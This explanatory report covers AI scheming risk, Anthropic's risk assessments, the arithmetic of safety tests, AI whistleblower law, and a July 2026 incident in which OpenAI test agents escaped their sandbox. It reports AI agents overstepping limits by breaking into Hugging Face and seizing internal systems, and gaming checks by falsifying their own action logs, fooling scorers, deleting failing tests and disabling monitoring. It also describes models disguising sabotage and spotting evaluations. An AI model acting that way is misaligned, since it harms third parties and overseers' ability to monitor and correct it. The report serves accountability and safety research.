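To scheme, a model needs aims that last beyond its current task, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting. It also has to understand that its developers are testing it and would retrain or withdraw it if they saw those aims. It then has to work out that behaving well now will give it more freedom later. Finally, it has to keep up the pretence through a vast number of tests and conversations without anyone noticing a slip.

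Training might give a model hostile aims that its developers neither intended nor noticed. Training rewards outputs that score well, and a model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check can earn the same score as one with good aims. However, ordinary training tasks are short and give a model no obvious reason to develop long-term aims. Elaborate concealment also takes reasoning that could otherwise go into the task, so training might weed it out. Researchers cannot tell from theory which tendency is stronger.

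Much bad behaviour by AI models is not scheming. A coding model may delete a test that its program keeps failing, then tell the user that everything works. That is deceptive, but the deception serves the user's task and ends with it. A scheming model would deceive people to pursue an aim that lasts beyond the task.

Anthropic defines misalignment more broadly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its definition in a post titled *Anthropic Risk Report* and broadly approves of it. The definition applies to a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context, rather than to the model as a whole. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for the model, and if it influences the model's output or plausibly could. The output itself may look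 harmless. Scheming counts even if it takes place entirely within a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one word or part of a word.

On this definition, a model might scheme in some situations and not in others, so whether AI is plotting may have no yes-or-no answer. The five per cent estimate would be a mild claim if it meant the chance that a model schemes at least once in its millions of conversations, but alarming if it meant the chance that a model schemes consistently towards the same end.

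### From scheming to catastrophe

A scheming model cannot do much harm without an opportunity, and it may fail when it tries. The full report behind Anthropic's 2025 risk assessment (Anthropic, 2025) describes several routes from misalignment to disaster. A model could copy itself out of the company's control and operate independently, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or distort decisions within a major government. Each route requires access, skill and a failure by the people and software meant to detect it.

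The chance of catastrophe by scheming is therefore a product:

chance of scheming × chance of a real opportunity × chance of success

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a scheming AI had a one in five chance of getting an opportunity to act and a one in five chance of succeeding if it did. A five per cent chance of scheming would then mean a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chances of opportunity and success rise as models become more capable and companies give them more to do. Kokotajlo told the senators that if companies automate their research, people would be like a board of directors over a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was happening. A superintelligent schemer in such a company would have constant opportunities and a high chance of success, so the chance of catastrophe would be close to the chance of scheming.

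Catastrophe could also happen without scheming, so the chance of catastrophe can be higher than the chance of scheming. People might misuse a model, or a model might use terrible means to complete a task its user set. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives the extreme example of a powerful model that is told to solve the climate crisis and concludes that it should eliminate the people causing it.

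### Do current models scheme?

Anthropic has published a series of reports on the question. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the models the company had in use in the summer of 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own misaligned aims would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers, and METR reviewed it externally.

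Part of the report's reasoning was that Claude Opus 4, its main subject, was similar enough to its predecessors that a sudden leap to competent scheming seemed unlikely. The report also relied on monitoring, including automated checks on how staff used the model for coding and on the changes it proposed to the company's software. Arguments from continuity are reasonable for a small step between models but weaker over many steps, because each model can resemble the last while the latest is very different from the one that people examined most thoroughly.

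By April 2026 Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. In a risk update that month, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. But the company had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had covered up what they were doing. According to Transformer, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that this behaviour reflected "attempts to solve a user-provided task at hand by unwanted means", and not a hidden goal.

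That distinction matters a great deal for the five per cent figure, because cheating to finish a job is not plotting. But drawing it requires inferring a model's motives from its behaviour and written reasoning, and a model that was good at scheming would try to make both look innocent.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, summarised the results of two kinds of sabotage test that AISI ran on Mythos Preview. In the first, AISI gave the model ordinary research work, and the model did not start to sabotage it. In the second, AISI supplied a history in which the model's earlier reasoning and actions were already partway towards sabotage, then let it carry on. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and frequently tried to disguise what it was doing.

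The first result is some evidence against scheming, although the institute limits that finding to the test environment. The second is harder to interpret. Language models learn to continue whatever text they are given, so a model that carries on with sabotage may only be staying consistent with that text. But the earlier models have the same tendency, so it does not by itself explain why the rate doubled. The disguises also show that the model can conceal its actions when the situation seems to call for it. Scheming would also require a lasting aim, and the tests provide no evidence of one.

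Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, questioned the logic of the April update. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", arguing that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. That conclusion depends on how reliably the assessment catches such models, and nobody has a model known to have developed scheming naturally to test it on. The discussion of Redwood's post also notes, more reassuringly, that models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, so a failed assessment would not yet be critical.

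Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026, which covers information up to 15 July, judged there to be a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. It argued that the models were probably not severely misaligned and, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, that they probably lacked the abilities to do catastrophic harm even if they were.

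Because of the second defence, an Anthropic employee who put the chance of scheming at one in twenty could still accept that the risk of catastrophe was low. But that reassurance will not last long, because it depends on limits that each new model is built to overcome.

Outsiders can check only some of Anthropic's evidence. The BIST Committee could not read all of METR's October study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because some passages were blacked out. Byrne asked for those passages on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, but called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the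 same heading and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

### Arithmetic: how much a passed test proves

A simple calculation shows how much safety tests can lower a five per cent estimate. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast about any real model.

Imagine 10,000 models, of which 500, or five per cent, are schemers. Each takes a safety test that a harmless model passes 99 per cent of the time. Of the 9,500 harmless models, 9,405 pass. Suppose the schemers usually recognise the test and behave well, so that 80 per cent of them pass. That makes 400. Among the 9,805 models that passed, the share of schemers is

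400 ÷ (400 + 9,405) ≈ 4.1 per cent.

The test has barely changed the estimate. If schemers recognised the test less often and only 20 per cent of them passed, they would make up 100 of the 9,505 models that passed, or about 1.1 per cent. The same method gives the chance that a model that fails the test is scheming.

| Share of schemers that pass | Chance of scheming after a pass | Chance of scheming after a failure |
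|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 81% |
| 80% | 4.1% | 51% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the first two rows, a failure is much more informative than a pass, because harmless models seldom fail. In the last row, schemers pass as often as harmless models, so the test cannot tell them apart. Kokotajlo expects real evaluations to reach that point. He told the senators that AIs increasingly understand when people are evaluating them, and that their behaviour in evaluations will "soon provide almost no evidence" of how they will behave in new situations. He cited the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which apparently had reasonable-looking scores on their alignment tests.

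More tests would help if each gave a scheming model a new chance to slip up. At the 80 per cent pass rate, ten independent passes would lower the estimate from five per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, in which case further passes would barely lower the estimate. Developers therefore learn more by reading a model's written reasoning, examining its internal calculations, or watching what it does in real work where it has no reason to suspect a test than by running more of the same tests.

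Kokotajlo doubts that some of these will last. He said that the period when people could follow a model's thinking by reading its reasoning seems to be ending, and that AIs have already tried to fool grading systems and doctor transcripts of their own activity. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

The initial estimate has to come from outside the calculation. Someone who starts at 0.1 per cent will end far below four per cent after the AI passes the same test, while someone who starts at 50 per cent will still be very worried. When tests are weak, people who disagreed about scheming will still disagree after seeing the results.

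### Arithmetic: five generations of models

The second calculation is also an illustration, not a forecast. Companies replace their models every few months, so a small chance of scheming in each generation could add up. If each of five generations had an independent five per cent chance of scheming, the chance that none would scheme is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent, which leaves about a 23 per cent chance that at least one would.

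The generations are probably not independent, because a company trains successive models on similar data, with similar methods, and checks them with similar tests. If those methods tend to produce schemers, they will probably do so repeatedly, and if they do not, all five generations may be safe. As long as each generation has a five per cent chance of scheming, the chance that at least one schemes is between five and 25 per cent. It is five per cent if either all the generations scheme or none do, and 25 per cent if no two could both be schemers.

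The assumption that the chance stays at five per cent from one model to the next is just as questionable. Later models will be better at the planning and concealment that scheming requires, which would raise the figure. Better training methods would lower it, and so would catching a schemer, since developers could study it and correct the next model. AI is also playing a growing part in its own development, and Kokotajlo warned the senators about "putting AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". A schemer that helped to train its successor might pass on its aims and so make one failure permanent.

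As in the single-model case, 23 per cent would be the chance of scheming at some point. A scheming AI would still need an opportunity to act, and would then have to succeed.

### Should policy rely on personal probabilities?

In September several politicians called for new safeguards soon after Hubinger published his estimate. Whether such estimates should influence policy depends partly on the alternatives. There are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity from which to calculate a probability, so any estimate must rely on judgement. Ministers who refuse to use one still have to decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if they assume that the risk is small. If they state a figure, others can at least challenge that assumption.

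People inside AI companies also work with unreleased models and see test results that never become public. Hubinger had reviewed Anthropic's first risk report from inside the company, so his view reflects information that MPs could not get from published documents. He also distinguished between present and future models, which someone who only wanted attention would have had less reason to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor, however, object that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. In the 2022 survey, for example, the typical respondent gave a five per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but ten per cent when the question specifically mentioned humanity losing control of advanced AI. The change of wording apparently doubled the estimate, even though the second answer should have been no higher than the first if the second question described one route to the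 same outcome.

The estimates also come from a small and unusual group. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take up safety research, and the most alarmed are more likely to resign and testify. Many of them know one another and read the same arguments, so similar estimates from them are not independent evidence. Some may also have commercial motives, since talk of world-changing danger can make a company's product sound powerful. Even people with inside knowledge disagree. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic, yet their estimates of "more likely than not" and "above ten per cent" differ widely, even allowing for the different events they describe.

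The companies' representatives gave New York's councillors no figure. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, described them as policy staff, who might not be the right people to ask. Even so, legislators are left with almost no numbers except the personal estimates of researchers and former employees.

These estimates can support some decisions better than others. A government that would want independent testing of frontier models even at a one per cent chance of disaster does not need to know whether the true figure is five or thirty per cent. The disagreement between experts matters more for a rule that bans models above a certain probability of catastrophe, because two competent assessors could put the same model on opposite sides of the line. Capability tests and required safeguards are a firmer basis for deciding which models to permit.

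Experts' probability estimates also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The BIST Committee wrote in November that this decision must ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament. An engineer may be the best judge of how likely a bridge is to collapse, but has no special authority to decide whether the public should drive across it.

Where data are scarce, regulators in other fields try to collect expert judgement systematically. Many experts answer the same precisely worded question and give their reasons. They may also answer test questions with known answers, so that the regulator can see whose judgement is reliable. The five per cent figure came from a remark by one unidentified employee, without any of these safeguards. An anonymous survey of technical staff at each AI company, asking about a named model, a defined event and a fixed period, would give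 MPs far better evidence.

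## Whether AI company staff can speak freely about danger

Two witnesses at the London hearing said that OpenAI had discouraged plain speaking while they worked there. Koopman reported that Kokotajlo had felt "pressure to mince my words a bit" in public. Kokotajlo also said that the company had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", and told the MPs that whether it is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous".

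Koopman's report does not name any withheld paper or any manager who withheld one. Companies also withhold research for ordinary reasons, such as to protect trade secrets or because reviewers find it weak. MPs could distinguish these cases from suppression by asking OpenAI which papers it withheld, who decided, and what reason they gave at the time.

Kokotajlo was evidently making the same complaint before he took it to British MPs. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him on a "chilling effect" among staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Both accounts come from Kokotajlo, so the earlier one does not independently corroborate the later one.

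### The exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Such an agreement can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it, because few will risk most of their savings on the assumption that it won't.

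OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed, and that it had never done so. This left open whether it could exclude its critics from tender offers, the private sales in which staff can sell their shares. Exclusion would have been a serious penalty, since shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell any other way.

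In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they objected that sweeping confidentiality terms kept them from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because these mostly protect people who report lawbreaking and the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal. They asked AI companies to:

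- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing staff who go public after other routes have failed.

### Departures and dismissals in autumn 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for twelve launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later he told Simon that the "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

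Robinson mainly criticised OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it does not answer his criticism, because a company can fix the cause of every failure and still learn about the next one too late. His complaint is about haste, so it lends little support to the claim that OpenAI silences its staff.

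Three dismissals bear on that claim more directly. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They gave their side in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Both say they followed the company's norms at the time. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which the IT department had failed to disconnect from hers, and reported it within minutes.

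The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, but it is useful evidence about OpenAI's culture because parts of it favour the company. The three wrote that until that week staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to draw on independent experts. They also mentioned that 394 employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. Their account supports Adler's concession that OpenAI may have changed since he left. It is also compatible with Kokotajlo's complaint, which was mainly about what staff could publish rather than what they could tell one another.

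The three feared that the dismissals were undoing that openness. Colleagues could no longer tell which working habits might get them dismissed, and some had become afraid to speak. Korbak and his co-signatories asked OpenAI for clear rules on contact with outside safety organisations, and for the independent auditors that Altman had promised in September. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

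### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit. In his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that a responsible company, or the United States, has to reach self-improving AI first. In his view, no company or country is prepared to build it safely.

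Bengio said he was not judging those who stay, and conceded that they have far more information and resources than the public. Korbak and his co-signatories made the same point when they called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense". Staff can also press for change from within, as the 394 signatories did. Hubinger's support for Coxon was persuasive partly because he still worked at Anthropic. If everyone who worries about safety leaves, the people who remain will be less likely to object to a reckless decision.

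These are good reasons to stay only if staff use their position. Bengio quoted Coxon's description of "almost resignation" among colleagues, who accepted the race and tried to do their own work as safely as they could, even if they saw a decent chance of disaster. Employees who are resigned in this way have access to information but neither change the company's decisions nor tell outsiders about them.

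Some staff who leave AI companies continue the same work elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. At METR he will be able to criticise the companies more freely. But outside evaluators depend on the companies for access, and Anthropic has already blacked out parts of one METR report.

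Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and told his readers that it lacked time and "people like you".

### UK law and dangers that are legal

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation. In Great Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers bring a claim against an employer that punishes them for doing so. An employment tribunal works through several questions:

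1. Is the person a worker? Employees and agency staff are, and so are some contractors.
2. Did they disclose information? It must include specific facts, so a bare opinion does not count.
3. Did they reasonably believe that the disclosure was in the public interest and tended to show something on the Act's list? The list includes crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to anyone's health or safety, and environmental damage, as well as attempts to conceal them.
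4. Did they tell someone whom the Act allows? Telling the employer is simplest. Going to an officially listed regulator requires more confidence that the information is true, and going to the press usually requires a good reason for not relying on the other routes.
5. Did the employer punish them because of the disclosure? If so, the tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit.

The health and safety category does not require a breach of the law. A worker who warns that a chemical tank is about to burst can have protection even if the tank meets every regulation. But the danger must already exist or be "likely", which is a difficulty for AI workers. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a possible future breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied the same test to health and safety, an employee who put the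 chance of extinction at ten per cent could lose protection because the event would not count as likely.

A lawyer could reasonably reply that people are in danger well before their deaths become probable. A tribunal might accept this argument, but an employee deciding whether to speak cannot be sure it would.

The requirement for specific facts is also a problem because many of the most serious warnings about AI are forecasts. "Nobody will be able to control superintelligence" is closer to an opinion, even if the speaker is an expert, while "The model disabled its monitoring on Tuesday and my manager released it anyway" is information.

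An employee could instead report a breach of a legal duty, but AI companies have few specific duties because the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. A company can usually ignore its own safety framework without breaking the law. The UK also has no frontier AI regulator for employees to approach. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified weak protection for whistleblowers as one of the gaps in UK law.

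The Act does limit agreements like OpenAI's. Any term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void, although an employer may still be able to restrict other criticism. Select committee witnesses are also protected by parliamentary privilege, which prevents UK courts from holding them liable for their evidence. That privilege would not bind a court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

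### California, the EU and Congress

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it the most important existing protection for frontier AI staff, but it does not cover the dangers described in "A Right to Warn" that break no law.

The state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, partly covers them. It protects certain employees who report a serious danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*, an early account of the bill, gave the thresholds for such a risk as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

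Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects and weakened other safeguards. The law now protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify, although people in that role may be the first to notice a problem. The law protects reports to managers and public authorities but not to journalists, so it would not cover a magazine essay like Robinson's.

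The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's existing whistleblower protection, which covers former staff and contractors as well as employees, to reports of breaches of the Act. Like California's general law, this protects only reports of illegality. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who reports that a company has neglected a serious danger may also be reporting a breach.

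The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were deterring staff from approaching the government. In August 2026, Sayidali and her co-authors were still urging Congress to expand its pending proposals.

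The bill would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to identify a broken law, which LawAI considers the bill's most important feature. They could report the danger to their managers, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. The word "specific" could still make it harder to protect someone worried about a general loss of control over future systems.

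The bill covers former employees and independent contractors, but AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, notes that it covers nobody beyond them. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends leaving the list of reportable risks open and suggests covering people at outside evaluation organisations. Evaluators at a group such as METR may see the same alarming test results as a company's staff.

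Whistleblower protection is less politically divisive than most AI regulation. Some prominent opponents of an earlier California safety bill approved of SB 53, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Legislators can support whistleblower protection without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and it should place little burden on a company with nothing to hide.

Even under a good law, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and other staff will conclude that speaking up is risky.

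### How far to trust former insiders

Former employees can report things no outsider saw, such as how a manager reacted to a draft, but their knowledge goes out of date. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the longest-serving people at OpenAI, so most of its staff must have joined after early 2023, and many probably never worked with Kokotajlo.

Adler's point about the word "dangerous" in particular is now dated. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that by 12 September 2026 Altman and Amodei were both urging caution in public, and Bengio wrote that their speeches to the UN Security Council were very similar to his own. It would be odd for OpenAI to forbid its staff to use a word that its chief executive had almost adopted. But a chief executive who warns about AI in general risks much less than an employee who says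 that a particular product is unsafe.

Outsiders can check some of what former insiders say. Adler told a Canadian parliamentary committee in January that ChatGPT had reinforced users' paranoid delusions the previous spring, months after he left OpenAI (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He said the company had publicly called addressing this kind of flattery a priority but had not tested for it, and that he had run such tests himself for less than a dollar. Other people can repeat the tests, so his evidence on this point deserves more weight than a recollection of office culture.

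A committee that invites only people who resigned over safety will hear an unusually bleak account, but staff who stay have reasons to keep quiet. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told the same Canadian committee that many people in AI privately accept that there is a threat of extinction but stay silent in public because they could lose a large financial reward. Miotti is a campaigner and did not say how many people he meant. Even so, the silence of current staff is weak evidence that they are content.

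The witnesses have interests too. Kokotajlo's reputation depends on his forecasts, and Adler's organisation, Guidelight AI Standards, may get more work if governments impose rules. But Kokotajlo was prepared to lose nearly $2 million to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, which is strong evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. The companies' representatives are current employees defending their employers' conduct, so MPs should discount their assurances at least as heavily as the witnesses' claims.

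People without a stake in any AI company share much of the concern. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a ten per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and is hardly neutral, but he did not conduct the survey. Its results make the warnings harder to dismiss as resentment or marketing, though academics cannot say whether OpenAI blocked a paper.

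Former insiders are the best witnesses available on whether staff can speak freely about danger, and documents could confirm or refute what they say. Their time at OpenAI gives them much less of an advantage over other experts on whether superintelligence would escape human control. MPs most lack evidence from people who still work at the companies. Select committees can take evidence in private and withhold a witness's name, so the committee could put the same questions to current staff at all four companies without asking them to risk their jobs by speaking publicly.

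## Incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests

Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI's culture rests largely on memory, but outsiders can use documented events to assess his claim that companies do not know how to control their models. The two most relevant incidents happened in July 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was testing them. In the other, an Anthropic model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project while AISI was testing it.

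### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target system. Companies run such tests to learn what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Instead it relied on a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and the company's other systems.

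The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold in a version with more safeguards, and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The prototype did most of the hacking. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, joined the attack on Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours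 when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code in Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one cluster of machines. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or software packages, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents did little harm for intruders with so much access, probably at least as much because of what they were looking for as because of Hugging Face's defences.

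### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test. Although OpenAI had not intended it, many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use did not offer a way in.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to look for clues about how to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

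Unlike an agent pursuing a score in this way, one plotting against people would have an aim that outlasts its task. The investigators reported no sign of such an aim. Simple score-seeking does not fit their findings either, since some agents ran experiments to help the others even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. The investigators attributed participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers". In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they took part anyway.

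At least 20 per cent of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained falsified entries, and all of these falsifications were small trials. Whenever the researchers saw agents explain why they tampered, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. This is evidence against scheming. But a falsified record misleads anyone who relies on it, including a person investigating afterwards, and the researchers could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated falsification.

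The investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the prototype. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said that, apart from the removals they had marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

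The agreed scope also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. Both questions bear heavily on Kokotajlo's claim.

### Missed warnings and the events of 19 July

The attack followed two months of similar behaviour, which OpenAI described in its technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
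| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared system and takes it offline |
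| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

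OpenAI had the information it needed to prevent the attack. The staff who handled the June alert identified the right test and saw that its agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded more quickly to some early signals, and that its incident leaders had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. It had also trained the prototype during the weeks when agents had a message board and unintended internet access, which may have reinforced the behaviour that appeared in July.

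On 19 July, agents gained high-level control over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. In one test, they took over a machine and moved on to others connected to it. In another, agents built on material that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. They also created connections that may have exposed some of the company's internal systems to internet traffic. These agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, which was OpenAI's next model at the time. The prototype's peculiarities therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour.

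OpenAI says that the activity in its own systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. That activity did lead to the discovery of the break-in, a week after the attack had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The outside investigation did not cover 19 July, so this part of the account depends on OpenAI's word.

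OpenAI could still restrain the agents and shut them down once it knew what was happening, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. In the first hours of 20 July its staff closed the message board and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, though it found one more version on 29 July. For twelve days before the shutdown, however, OpenAI had not been supervising the agents in any useful sense.

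### OpenAI's explanation and changes

OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of causes. Models often learn to satisfy a test instead of doing the work it is meant to measure, and training them to persist can make this worse. The sandbox depended on software with previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its commercial products would have classified the activity as unsafe, but they were not running during the tests.

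If that is correct, the incident is weak evidence about the products people use every day, but stronger evidence about work inside the company, where staff use new models before anyone else and where Kokotajlo expects the greatest danger to arise. A safeguard that is switched off during internal work cannot protect against a model that is dangerous before release.

OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It includes tighter limits on network access and automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The Next Web (2026) reported that alerts now go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic in severe cases.

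The 30-minute rule is a real improvement. The June alert was genuine, so under the new rule the staff who received it would have had to pause the test. But the rule works only if an alert reaches someone. OpenAI said in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

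Outsiders also have trouble checking OpenAI's progress. When House Democrats asked about the incidents, the company described its new procedures but did not provide the agents' logs, according to The Next Web. Congressman Greg Casar called the refusal deeply concerning.

### "I cannot assure the committee"

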